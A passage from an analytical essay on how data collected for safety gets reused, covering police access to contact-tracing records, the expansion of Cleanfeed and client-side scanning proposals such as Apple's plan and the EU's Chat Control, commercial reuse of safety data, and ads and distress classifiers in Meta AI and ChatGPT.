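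The match happens on Ben's phone and is never reported to the server. If police demanded the server's contents, they would get random keys from infected people, but no list of anyone's contacts. With TraceTogether, by contrast, Ana's phone would have uploaded its record of Ben, and the ministry could have looked up his number.

9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) explained that police couldn't have misused the Apple and Google system as they misused Luca, because it doesn't track locations. TraceTogether didn't track locations either, so the more important protection is that no central body can connect the Apple and Google system's codes to people and their contacts.

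Some risks remained. Police who seized Ana's and Ben's phones could in principle generate codes from Ana's keys and look for them on Ben's phone, which would show that the two had been near each other. Someone who placed Bluetooth receivers around a city could record codes and later use the published keys to reconstruct an infected person's movements. Ben might also guess who had infected him if he had met only one person on the day of exposure. The design protected only the apps that used it. Germany's federal Corona-Warn-App did, but a person could also have Luca on the same phone and use it to leave a name and address at every restaurant they visited.

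The design also hindered public health work, because health officials had no contact list either and could not call Ben or check that he had stayed at home. Singapore had planned to use the system but dropped it as unsuited to local conditions, according to *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview* (2020), a transcript from the country's foreign ministry. Singapore later credited TraceTogether and its other digital tools with cutting the average contact-tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half.

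| System | Promise | Law | Where the data sat | Attempted reuse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | Contact tracing only | General police powers; from February 2021, seven categories of offense | On phones; the government could identify users | One request, in a murder case | No useful data; no further request by April 2022 |
| Luca | Infection control | Federal limit to contact tracing | With the operator, for release to health offices | Mainz investigators sought witnesses | Police got data on 21 people; officials disagreed about legality |
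| SafeWA | Contact tracing only | General police powers; ban from June 2021 | Cloud storage under the state health department | Seven police applications | Three releases, then the ban |
| Check In Qld | Contact tracing | Police could get a warrant | State check-in records | A warrant over a stolen gun and taser | Police got data, then tightened their own rules |
| Victoria's check-in system | Contact tracing | Police could get a warrant | State health department | Requests from police and a credit-checking company | The department refused |
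| COVIDSafe | Health officials only | Dedicated statute with criminal penalties | On phones until an infected user agreed to upload | Unclear | Unclear whether anyone tested the ban |
| Apple and Google design | Set by each app | Varied by country | On phones; the server held infected users' keys | No central contact list to demand | Contacts also hidden from health officials |

Chatbot flags are closer to SafeWA records than to Ben's list of codes, because the company holds the flags, can read them and usually knows whose account they concern.

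### Trust and uptake

The available figures show no collapse in the use of contact-tracing apps, although critics of police access often predicted that people would stop using them. The monitoring researcher Monique Mann told InnovationAus that police use "undermines the entire system and the community's trust in it."

TraceTogether's participation rate was 78% when Balakrishnan made the clarification in January 2021, and it passed 80% by February. By April 30 the program had 4.9 million users, about 92% of the population over six, and only 1,155 people had asked to leave. In Western Australia, check-ins held steady in the week after the news, according to The Mandarin's *Who's been looking at your check-in data?*.

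These numbers measure trust poorly, because many people had little choice. Uptake in Singapore was slow at first because of privacy worries. It rose to almost 80% after the government gave assurances and decided to require TraceTogether for entry to places such as malls, according to Inquirer's *Singapore admits police can access contact-tracing data*. Someone who distrusted the program but needed groceries would still count as a user. In Western Australia, refusing to check in was an offense, although police had issued no fines by mid-2021. The figures also don't measure how many people left their phones at home or gave a false name.

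Pritam Singh, Singapore's opposition leader, said in his speech on the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill on investigatory exceptions to TraceTogether* that the government's handling of the matter had eroded trust among some members of the public. He was reporting conversations with residents, which are weaker evidence than a survey. The disclosures seem to have angered people without driving many of them out of systems they needed for daily life. A voluntary service could fare worse, since its users can leave or stop sharing information.

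### The cost of refusing police

Balakrishnan argued that it would be unreasonable to put a class of data beyond police reach when lives were at stake, and later called it "unconscionable" to inhibit police work, according to TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021). Tan gave the example of police trying to prevent a second terrorist attack, when contact records might lead them to the remaining attackers in time. Batemans Bay Post's *Top WA cop defends accessing tracing data* reported that Dawson, in Western Australia, made no apologies for using check-ins to find witnesses to Martin's murder.

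This is a serious argument, and the data does sometimes help police. In Mainz it led them to 21 potential witnesses. But the known benefits are small. The TraceTogether request produced nothing useful, and Queensland police found their gun through a more thorough search. Martin's killer pleaded guilty, so there was no trial to show whether the check-ins had contributed to the arrest. These few cases can't establish how valuable the data would be over many years, but they give little support to the claim that investigations depended on it.

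Another argument for denying police access to contact-tracing data is that they lose nothing they had before the pandemic. The records existed only because governments asked for them, often with a promise about how they would be used, and detectives still had witnesses, cameras, and phone and bank records. This argument has some force, but it is weaker than it seems. Phone records were once a new source of evidence too, and a murder victim's family would find little comfort in knowing that police in 2019 would also have lacked contact-tracing data.

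The stronger objection is that police use breaks the promise made to people who installed the app. A government that thinks police should have the data in murder cases can say so before anyone installs it. Singapore set out its terms belatedly, in a February 2021 law, but residents at least knew them from then on. Western Australia chose to keep its original promise, and its ban on police use applies even to murder cases.

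Victoria later proposed a rule between the two. Its pandemic bill would let police obtain contact-tracing data only with a warrant from the state's Supreme Court, and only if there was an imminent threat to someone's life, health, safety or welfare, according to InnovationAus' *Victoria moves to block police from COVID check-in data*. Tan's terrorism example would probably pass that test. In the Martin case, police could not have obtained the check-ins merely to solve a murder that had already happened, but they might have if they could show that a revenge killing was about to follow.

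## Content scanning and the growth of what is searched for

In the contact-tracing cases, police wanted records that a health system had already collected. A system that scans content can also change when someone adds to the list of things it looks for, even if the software, the operator and the users stay the same.

The web filter Cleanfeed is an example of function creep. The British telecoms company BT introduced it in 2004 to block images of child sexual abuse. In 2011 a court ordered BT to block a film piracy site and named Cleanfeed as a way to comply.

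### Cleanfeed and Newzbin2

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British child-protection organization, compiles a list of web addresses where it has found images of child abuse. It updates the list twice a day and sends it, encrypted, to internet providers. Cleanfeed checked BT customers' web traffic against such a list in two stages, as the computer security blog Light Blue Touchpaper explained. The network first picked out requests to any server that hosted a listed page and diverted them to a separate machine. That machine then compared each request's full address with the list and blocked any match.

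Until 2011 BT used Cleanfeed only to block child abuse sites. But the filter checked addresses against a list without examining the pages themselves, so anyone who could add to the list could have blocked any other site.

BT had considered this risk from the start. As McIntyre recounts in *Newzbin2* (2011), a BT director told an association of network operators in 2004 that BT would "simply cancel the project" if the pressure to extend it became too great. The director also thought copyright holders were unlikely to choose BT as a defendant.

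Six Hollywood studios later sought a court order to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find and download pirated films. The studios had already won a case against the company behind an earlier version of the site, but unknown operators had reopened it from abroad. Section 97A of Britain's copyright act lets the High Court issue an injunction against an internet provider that knows someone is using its service to infringe copyright. A film industry representative said the studios chose BT because it was the largest provider and already had the technology in Cleanfeed. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) reproduces the studios' draft order, which stated that BT would comply if it used Cleanfeed.

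BT objected that the order would restrict free expression without being "prescribed by law," as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. Under that requirement, a restriction must be clear enough for people to foresee what the law demands. The judge, Richard Arnold, replied that the order was clear because it merely required BT to use "an existing technical solution which BT already employs for a different purpose." BT accepted that this was feasible and did not argue that it would cost too much. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court also rejected BT's claim that the order would impose general monitoring, which EU law prohibited. Arnold added that the order would be justified even if it kept only a minority of users from the site. The final order, printed in SCL's *Newzbin Block* (October 2011), gave BT 14 days to comply.

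The case doesn't quite establish McIntyre's conclusion that function creep was inevitable once Cleanfeed had shown that blocking could work. Section 97A applied to providers with or without a filter, and the studios planned to seek similar orders against BT's competitors. Cleanfeed made the order easier to obtain and to draft, but the studios might have won without it.

The case is better evidence that BT's plan to cancel the project was a poor safeguard. Switching Cleanfeed off in 2011 would have let BT's customers reach the child abuse sites again, and the court could still have ordered BT to block Newzbin2 by other means.

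Record companies and football's Premier League soon obtained similar orders. After Newzbin2, the providers stopped opposing these applications and only negotiated the wording, so judges granted most of them without a hearing, as Arnold noted in the High Court's *Cartier International AG v British Sky Broadcasting* (2014).

That case extended website blocking to trade marks. Richemont, the owner of Cartier and Montblanc, asked the court to make the five largest providers block six websites that sold counterfeit goods. Trade mark owners had no equivalent of section 97A, so Arnold relied on the court's general power to grant an injunction when it is "just and convenient." The Court of Appeal upheld the orders in *Cartier International AG v British Sky Broadcasting Limited* (2016) and noted that the success of copyright blocking had prompted Richemont to apply.

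Adding a site was also cheap. Sky, one of the five providers, spent in the mid-hundreds of pounds to implement a new copyright order. An unopposed order cost about £14,000 per site to obtain. In *Cartier International AG and others v British Telecommunications Plc and another* (2018), the UK Supreme Court ruled that rights holders must pay the providers' reasonable costs of compliance, but costs this low are unlikely to deter a film studio or a luxury watchmaker.

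The blocking systems acquired a new purpose and new target categories, and their beneficiaries changed from abused children to film studios and watchmakers. They are an imperfect example of function creep under Koops's definition, because lawyers argued over the extensions in open court and a civil liberties organization intervened in the trade mark case. But Arnold's reasoning in Newzbin2 shows how a change of purpose can look like a small technical step. The consequences for users were mild, since the filter blocked pages without reporting users to anyone.

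### Apple's plan to scan photos

A scanner that reports people raises the stakes of any addition to its list. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would look for child abuse images among the photos that customers uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Part of the work would happen through client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's own device before the device encrypts or uploads it. In a security review, Apple (2021) described the process:

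1. Child-safety organizations supply hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known abuse images. Apple keeps a hash only if at least two organizations under different governments have independently submitted it.
2. Apple encrypts the resulting list and builds it into the operating system, in the same form for every user in the world.
3. When someone uploads a photo to iCloud, the phone computes the photo's hash with a program called NeuralHash and compares it with the list. NeuralHash can recognize a picture even after someone has cropped or resized it.
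4. The phone uploads an encrypted "safety voucher" with the photo. The voucher holds the result of the comparison and a low-resolution copy of the picture. The phone itself can't tell whether the photo matched.
5. Apple's servers cannot read the vouchers until the account passes a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches. After that they can open only the vouchers of matching photos.
6. A second hashing program checks the copies, and Apple's reviewers then look at them. If the reviewers see child abuse images, they disable the account and report the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

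The phone would also mix in fake vouchers so Apple could not count an account's matches below the threshold. Some of these protections came late. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reported that Apple had originally planned to rely on the American center's list alone and had not made the threshold public.

The threshold protects people very well from accidental matches. When Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with the list, it got three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. For someone with 10,000 photos, the expected number of false matches is

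10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01.

About one such person in a hundred would have at least one false match. If errors are independent across photos, the chance of 30 false matches is around 4 in 10^93, which is effectively zero. Apple aimed to keep this chance below one in a trillion for any account, and by the same calculation a threshold of 30 achieves that for libraries of up to almost six million photos. Errors aren't fully independent, because someone may take 40 nearly identical pictures of a sunset, and if one falsely matches, the others may too. The second hash and the reviewers would probably catch such a case.

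These safeguards don't help if someone changes the list. Suppose a government gets a set of protest posters added to it, and a student has saved 40 of them. The student's phone will produce about 40 matches, well over the threshold. Those matches are correct because the posters are on the list, so the student would be flagged to Apple's reviewers even if the false match rate were zero.

Apple had anticipated this danger. Its review assumed that a child-safety organization might include other images in its list, by mistake or under coercion. To be searched for, a poster would have to be on lists in two jurisdictions. Apple planned to publish a fingerprint of the whole list so that users could check that they had the same list as everyone else and auditors could confirm where its entries came from. Reviewers would see that a poster wasn't child abuse and would not report the student. MacRumors'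 *Apple Addresses CSAM Detection Concerns, Will Consider Expanding System on Per-Country Basis* (2021) reported that, the day after the announcement, Apple had cited the threshold and the manual review as a similar defense against a corrupt organization. Apple also promised to refuse any request to add other images or to have its reviewers report other material.

These protections work best against a secret change and are much weaker against a law that openly requires Apple to search for something else. Two governments might both want the same terrorist video on the list, and Apple's reviewers would have instructions to confirm the matches. The published fingerprint would show only that everyone had the new list. The remaining protection would be Apple's promise to refuse, and keeping it could mean giving up sales in a large country.

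Apple announced a safer design at the same time. In its Messages app, software on a child's phone would warn the child about sexually explicit pictures if a parent had turned the feature on. The software could also notify the parents of a child under 13 who chose to view or send one anyway. It would not notify Apple, so Apple would have no reports to give to police even if somebody changed what the classifier detected.

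Apple postponed the iCloud plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In August 2023 the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, pressed the company to revive it. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, refused in a letter that *Wired* published. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new openings and could lead to a "slippery slope of unintended consequences." He warned that searching for one type of content could create a desire to search encrypted messages for other types.

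Apple had thus adopted the concern it had tried to answer two years earlier. The letter carries some weight because Apple knew the design better than anyone, but it is an argument rather than evidence, and Apple had an interest in defending its decision. Neuenschwander didn't say that any government had asked for additions to the list. Apple never launched the system, so its promise to refuse such requests was never tested.

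### The European proposal

EU legislators were already considering a search of encrypted messages when Neuenschwander wrote. In May 2022 the European Commission had proposed a regulation, which critics call "Chat Control," that would let authorities order a service to scan its users' content for child sexual abuse. The proposal covered services with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so those services would have needed client-side scanning.

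It targeted three categories: known material, new material and grooming. Known material consists of images already confirmed as abuse, which hash matching can find. New material consists of images not yet in any database, so a classifier has to judge what they show. Grooming is when an adult approaches a child online intending to abuse them, and detecting it requires software to judge the meaning of a conversation. The software is likely to make more mistakes with new images and grooming because it has no confirmed original to compare them with.

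Europol, the EU's police agency, reportedly wanted to go further. In September 2023 Balkan Insight described the minutes of a July 2022 meeting between Europol and the Commission, held two months after the proposal. According to the minutes, Europol wanted law enforcement to receive the scanning data unfiltered, because even an innocent image might one day be useful. It also suggested that detection would help in fighting other kinds of crime. A Commission official advised it to be realistic, given how sensitive the proposal was. The minutes show that a powerful agency was interested in other targets before any law existed, but they don't show that scanning was extended to those targets. In late 2026 the negotiators' dispute was still about child sexual abuse.

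The proposal shrank over several years. In 2023 the European Parliament rejected scanning encrypted messages and called for detection orders to be limited in time, approved by a judicial authority and used only as a last resort. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped compulsory scanning from its own position in November 2025. Critics quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (2025) said the new text would still reward or penalize services according to whether they scanned "voluntarily."

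In 2021 the EU adopted temporary rules that let providers voluntarily scan messages for child abuse despite the EU's confidentiality law. It later extended the rules, and they expired in 2026. That spring Parliament rejected the automated assessment of unknown content by a single vote, according to a post by the campaigner Patrick Breyer that Tsai quoted. In July the EU revived the rules until 2028, as CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reported. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) described a political maneuver by Parliament's president that got the measure through. End-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

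The permanent regulation would give voluntary scanning a lasting legal basis if the Council prevails. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, summed up the dispute as whether services may scan all users voluntarily or must scan suspects. Rudl reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) that a negotiating round at the end of September failed to settle the scanning of private chats. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net, 2026) describes a leaked German diplomatic cable of November 18 that showed the governments also disagreed among themselves.

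| Position | Whose messages | Target categories | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2022 | Users of a service under an order, including encrypted services | Known material, new material and grooming | Authorities |
| Parliament, November 2026 | Specific users | Known material | A judge |
| At least nine governments, November 2026 | All users of a service that chooses to scan | Known material, new material and grooming | The provider |
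| Other governments, November 2026 | All users of a service that chooses to scan | Known material, in some cases with new material | The provider |

Child-protection groups have a strong reason to want scanning to cover more than known material. Hash matching can't identify a child whose abuser has just begun sharing pictures, and detecting grooming might prevent the abuse. In December 2025 Eurochild, a network of children's organizations, quoted a coalition's call for a permanent legal basis covering every form of child sexual abuse, including grooming. The Commission has also said that some providers don't search at scale across the EU because they are unsure of the law.

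The evidence is stronger for scanning that only looks for known images. The IWF wrote in November 2025 that this technology is effective, already in use and protective of privacy, but those claims don't automatically apply to software that scans conversations for signs of grooming. Spain's representative reported that civil society groups had found over 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok, which shows that the problem is serious but is less informative about private messages. A representative of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft pointed out that the Commission's own assessment did not clearly establish whether mass scanning is proportionate.

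Opponents objected most to scanning people who are not under suspicion. Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator in Parliament, told Rudl that a text permitting mass surveillance would be unlawful and would not survive in court. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

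By June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content. Ireland, which held the Council's rotating presidency, then proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the voluntary scheme (Reuter, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026). The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. The change would be a safeguard rollback in Verfassungsblog's sense because it would add no target category but could expose many more messages to scanning.

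In early December 2026, negotiators had not yet agreed on the permanent regulation. The governments' ambassadors met on December 2, and the negotiators hoped to finish on December 8. If they fail, the temporary rules, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, will continue to allow voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages until April 3, 2028. The EU first adopted temporary rules in 2021, so by then such rules will have been in force for nearly seven years, with one interruption.

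### The slippery-slope argument

Neuenschwander's letter and many criticisms of the EU proposal rest on a slippery-slope argument. It accepts that a search for child abuse images may be good in itself, and opposes it because of what it could lead to. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A scanner built to find one kind of content can find other kinds at little extra cost.
2. Someone with influence will want it to.
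3. People who have accepted the original search will find it harder to refuse a wider one.
4. Legal and technical limits will not reliably prevent the wider search.
5. The harm of the wider search would outweigh the good of the original one.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh explained how one decision can make another more likely even when many supporters of the first oppose the second. One way this happens is that the first decision lowers the cost of the second. A city that would never buy cameras to track its residents might buy some to deter muggers. Tracking residents would then cost much less because the cameras would already be installed. Cleanfeed is an example, since BT could block Newzbin2 with equipment it had bought for another purpose.

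Some scanners are harder to redirect. A classifier trained to recognize grooming will not find counterfeit watches, and engineers would need new examples and more testing to build one that does. Scanners are cheapest to redirect when they work from a list or written instructions. A chatbot company whose reasoning model follows a written policy is therefore in much the same position as BT.

The Hollywood and Europol examples support the claim that someone will want a wider search, but that does little to show that the search will widen, because police and companies ask for many things they don't get. The studios also wanted to stop piracy long before Cleanfeed existed, so a scanner may only offer a new way to meet an old demand.

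Volokh offered several reasons why people might then give in. Some people judge what is acceptable by existing law, so a scanning law can make scanning seem normal. Others dislike unequal treatment, and could ask why a company searches for abused children but not for the victims of terrorism. People may also let a small change pass because opposing it doesn't seem worth the trouble. Legal precedent can have a similar effect without changing public opinion, as when Richemont, encouraged by the copyright orders, sought one for trade marks.

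Accepting one search can make the next harder to refuse, but organized opposition can overcome this tendency. A first step can also put people on guard. Apple's critics stopped its plan before it began, and EU legislators spent years narrowing the Commission's proposal. Western Australia's Parliament ended police access to check-in data within days of the public learning about it.

In *Bugs in our Pockets*, computer security researchers Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argued that a client-side scanning system that began with child abuse material would come under enormous pressure to search for other content, and they saw no dependable way to resist it. They also argued that such scanning creates serious risks for everyone while giving law enforcement help that is at best problematic, since criminals could evade it and others could abuse it. They rejected supporters' claim that scanning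 on the device is a security feature, because it searches where people keep their notes, messages and family photos.

Apple's design partly addresses this problem. Its requirement for two jurisdictions would have made it difficult to add to the list secretly, and its use of a single worldwide list would have made an open addition easy to notice. The law can also impose limits, including constitutional limits on what a government may compel a company to scan, but these last only as long as courts and legislators maintain them. Negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the EU's rules, and within six months the presidency was proposing to weaken the protection for those messages.

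Even if scanning for child abuse images is likely to expand to other material, the expansion may not be bad enough to justify giving up the original search. Few people would regard a block on fake Cartier watches as a disaster, and adding videos of terrorist killings would have broad support. The children in abuse images are being harmed now. Critics have to show that the likely additions include something much worse, such as a search for political dissent, and that it would affect enough people to outweigh the benefit to the children whom scanning could help.

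A chain of likely premises can still be unlikely as a whole. If someone gives each of the first four premises a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance of a wider search by this route is 0.7^4, or about 24%. That would be a serious, though perhaps not decisive, reason to hesitate before putting a scanner on every phone. Someone who agrees about cost, demand and public acceptance but gives the limits only a 20% chance of failing would arrive at about 7%. Much of the disagreement between Apple and its critics in 2021 was over how likely the limits were to fail.

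## Safety data used for advertising and product development

Police forces and film studios had to ask a system's operator or a court for what they wanted. A company that runs a safety system can reuse the data without asking anyone, and may profit from it. Two social networks, a family safety app and a crisis helpline made commercial use of data that people had given for protection.

### Security phone numbers at Twitter and Facebook

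In 2013 Twitter (now X) began asking users for a phone number or email address to make their accounts more secure, without mentioning that it would also use them for advertising. It could use these to reset a password, unlock a blocked account or send a login code. More than 140 million people provided them from 2014 to 2019, according to the US Federal Trade Commission.

Twitter matched the phone numbers people had added to keep hackers out of their accounts with numbers supplied by advertisers. A shoe shop, for example, might have its past customers' numbers or buy a list from a data broker, a company that trades in personal information. Twitter could then show the shop's ads to people whose accounts had those numbers.

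Twitter itself disclosed the practice in 2019, according to *FTC Fines Twitter $150 Million for Using Security Features for Targeted Advertising*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy. Three years later, the FTC announced a settlement that required Twitter to pay $150 million, or slightly more than a dollar per affected user, and barred it from profiting from the data it had collected deceptively. A 2011 FTC order had already forbidden Twitter to misrepresent its privacy and security practices, but it hadn't prevented the reuse.

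In July 2019, the US government accused Facebook of asking users for phone numbers as a security measure without effectively disclosing that it would use them for advertising. Facebook did this between November 2015 and March 2018, according to the complaint quoted in World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order*. Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty, but most of the case concerned other matters. The phone numbers were the sixth count in a complaint that also covered facial recognition settings shown to about 60 million users, according to a Department of Justice court filing (2019). The settlement, which a court entered in April 2020, bars Facebook from using phone numbers for advertising if it collected them for a security feature, according to the law firm Hunton.

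Both cases depended on deception. If Twitter had stated beside the phone number box that it would also use the number for ads, the FTC would have had a much weaker case, even though advertisers could still have found the same people.

### Life360

Life360 is a phone app that shows parents where their children are, detects car crashes and sends emergency alerts. The Markup's *The Popular Family Safety App Life360 Is Selling Precise Location Data* (2021) revealed that the company was selling users' locations to about a dozen data brokers. The app had 33 million users. Life360 said it didn't sell data on children under 13, and older users could opt out in the privacy settings.

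The company removed names and phone numbers but kept each phone's advertising ID and coordinates. A buyer could often work out who owned a phone by looking at where it was at night.

Life360's privacy policy mentioned the sales, and small print on the screen that asked for location access listed "tailored advertising" among the uses. Samira Madi, a student who had used the app since she was 15, told The Markup that she had accepted the use of her location for ads but had "no idea it would be passed around this way." Her reaction suggests that a user can agree to a new use of their data without agreeing to share it with every new recipient.

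Revenue from selling location data grew from $693,000 in 2016 to $16 million in 2020, nearly a fifth of the company's total. Chris Hulls, the chief executive, said that these sales kept the core services free for most users and that some of those services had saved lives. This is a reasonable defense, since families that couldn't afford a subscription still got the app. But the company lost $16.3 million in 2020 even with the sales, and would have lost about twice as much without them if its costs had stayed the same, so it had a strong reason to keep selling the data.

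The public learned the scale of Life360's data sales from former employees of the company and of two data brokers. Researchers often discover such sales by finding brokers' code inside an app, but Life360 sent the data from its own servers, where outsiders couldn't see the transfer.

After the story, Life360 said it would stop selling precise locations to the brokers, except to Arity, a subsidiary of the insurer Allstate. It said it would also sell aggregated data, such as the number of people who drove past a supermarket, to the analytics company Placer.ai. But in August 2024 it began selling audience segments, groups of people whom advertisers can target, through LiveRamp's marketplace. The Capitol Forum's *Life360* (2025) counted more than 4,600 segments, including frequent visitors to bars and households with incomes under $15,000.

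After publicity ended most of its sales of precise locations, Life360 found another way to sell what it knew about where people went. It told The Capitol Forum that it gives LiveRamp no precise locations, only audiences such as visitors to a named brand. This is an improvement, because advertisers no longer get a record of a person's movements through the day, but data from a safety app still helps decide which ads people see. About 3.6 million people asked to opt out of sales during 2024, while the app had over 83 million monthly users by June 2025.

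### Crisis Text Line

Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose trained volunteers text with people in crisis. In 2016 it promised on its website that there would be "no commercial use" of its data, adding "Never ever ever," according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2022). It nevertheless removed identifying details from conversations and shared them with Loris.ai, a for-profit company that the nonprofit's founder had started and that the nonprofit partly owned.

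Loris used the data to develop software that helps customer service agents judge a customer's mood and write a suitable reply. The company advertised that its AI drew on an analysis of nearly 200 million messages, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

The helpline reached this point gradually. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), the technology scholar danah boyd, a founding member of its board, described the decisions along the way:

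1. The helpline stored messages so that one counselor could take over from another.
2. It used past conversations to improve the training of new counselors.
3. It analyzed incoming messages so that, at busy times, counselors could first answer the people at greatest physical risk.
4. It let outside researchers study conversations after removing identifying details.
5. Volunteers said their training also helped them at work, so the board let the founder create Loris to train companies' employees, using what the helpline had learned.

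The first three uses helped people in crisis directly, and the fourth could help them through better research. The fifth was further from the helpline's mission, and Loris's eventual product was for handling customer complaints. This is close to Koops's description of changes that look linear but are not. Each decision resembled the one before it, and the board modeled the agreement with Loris on its agreements with researchers.

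The helpline had a better defense than the other companies. Its board had refused to sell data to insurers and other would-be buyers, and it gave Loris only controlled access. The helpline also needed money to keep operating, partly because large technology companies were sending it people in crisis without paying a fair share of the cost. Another reason boyd voted for Loris was the hope that if more people learned to calm a crisis, fewer would need the helpline.

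Crisis Text Line also said that its relationship with Loris was public and that it sent every texter a link to its terms. Dena Trujillo, its chief executive, wrote in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (2025) that the organization had never made money from personally identifiable information and ultimately gained nothing financially from sharing data with Loris.

Removing names makes texters harder to recognize, but it doesn't show that they would have agreed to the use. The link to the terms is weak evidence of agreement, because boyd had assumed from the start that nobody in crisis would read them. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* suggested a better test by asking readers to imagine texting the helpline and being told that the conversation would help a for-profit subsidiary build a customer support tool. Some people would probably stop texting, and for a suicidal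 person that could be worse than any leak of anonymized data.

Politico reported on the arrangement on January 28, 2022, and the publicity led the helpline to end it three days later. The helpline announced the decision in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) and said it had asked Loris to delete the data. By then Loris had not accessed any data for about two years. The board had frozen the agreement after employees raised wider concerns about the organization in June 2020, and planned to reconsider it in 2022. Deleting the messages would not by itself undo the effects of training Loris's software on them.

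### Ads in Meta AI and ChatGPT

Chatbot companies have been more open about advertising than Twitter was about its use of phone numbers. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use text and voice conversations with its Meta AI assistant to personalize ads on Facebook and Instagram. The change took effect on December 16, and users could not opt out, as Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*.

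Meta said it would not base ads on conversations about sensitive topics, including health, sexual orientation, political views, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership (MacRumors, 2025). The company left the EU, Britain and South Korea out of the plan. It also left out WhatsApp conversations "for now," according to TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see*.

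To exclude conversations about health, Meta has to recognize them. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, points out that it is unclear how Meta will do this. A question about abortion clinics is easy to identify, but someone who asks for loose dresses, ginger tea and a quieter job may be revealing a pregnancy without mentioning health.

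OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. The ads appear below answers for adults on the free plan and Go, a paid plan. The software chooses an ad using the current conversation, the advertiser's bid and the advertiser's description of the conversations where its product might be relevant. If the user has personalization turned on, it can also use past chats and ChatGPT's memory of the user. Advertisers see totals, such as the number of clicks, but never the conversations, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Users can turn personalization off, and those on the free plan can remove ads by accepting lower usage limits.

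When the test began, OpenAI said ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics." The company narrowed this rule within months. In April it stopped automatically blocking ads in conversations where users ask for medical, legal or financial advice. It also began accepting some health, financial and legal advertisers in the United States.

OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on November 20, 2026, still rule out ads in many conversations. The company says some, such as those about gore or fraud, are bad for an advertiser's brand, and that in others an ad could feel intrusive to a vulnerable user. The second group includes conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user or someone close to them, significant mental distress, grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The policies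 also do not allow ads in conversations involving a suicidal crisis.

OpenAI's April change allowed ads in more conversations, which made its advertising system depend more on inferring the user's state of mind. A program can keep ads out of every medical conversation by recognizing the topic. To show ads beside a general question about insomnia but not beside one from somebody who lies awake in despair, it also has to infer how the person feels.

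### A distress classifier that withholds ads

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that his wife has died and asks which tea might help him sleep. A tea company would want to advertise to him, but OpenAI's policy rules out an ad because he is grieving. The software can apply that policy only if it detects his grief, so the advertising system acts on an estimate of his emotional state even though the only result is that he sees no ad.

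OpenAI doesn't say in its ad policies whether this software is the same as the classifiers that look for users in danger. If it is, OpenAI is also using a safety system for advertising. If OpenAI built a separate classifier, nobody has reused the safety flags, but OpenAI has two systems that look for distress, one of which exists because the company sells ads. Separate systems keep the purposes apart, but they are not obviously more private.

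OpenAI uses age prediction for both safety and advertising, since its restricted version for suspected teenagers has no ads. Withholding ads also protects teenagers, but the system misses those who see ads while logged out, because it has no account to assess. OpenAI says it limits ads shown to logged-out users to ones suitable for all ages.

If a chatbot is going to carry ads at all, I think these protective uses are better than keeping every sign of distress out of the advertising system. A company that did that on principle would show ads to suicidal people.

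Advertising could still influence where a company sets the threshold. For example, if 10,000 of a million conversations involve real distress, a loose threshold might withhold ads from 9,500 of them and from 50,000 ordinary conversations. A strict one might withhold ads from 7,000 distressed conversations and 5,000 ordinary ones. The strict threshold would let the company show ads in 45,000 more ordinary conversations, but also in 2,500 more where somebody is in distress. If the safety team used the same threshold, making it stricter to increase ad revenue would also cause the team to miss more people in danger. Age prediction creates a similar incentive, because the company earns money by showing ads to teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults. There is no evidence that OpenAI has set either threshold with revenue in mind.

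As with the 16-year-old's self-harm flag, a company could later use a distress score to choose ads. OpenAI's current policies forbid this, but distress could still affect ads indirectly. Software trained on clicks might show lonely people certain ads at two in the morning because they tend to click on them, even if nobody designed it to target loneliness. The widower's conversation might also affect the ads he sees the next day, when he asks about weekend trips. OpenAI doesn't allow ads in the sensitive conversation itself, but its rules are less clear about whether the memory of that conversation can shape later ads.

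| Practice | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
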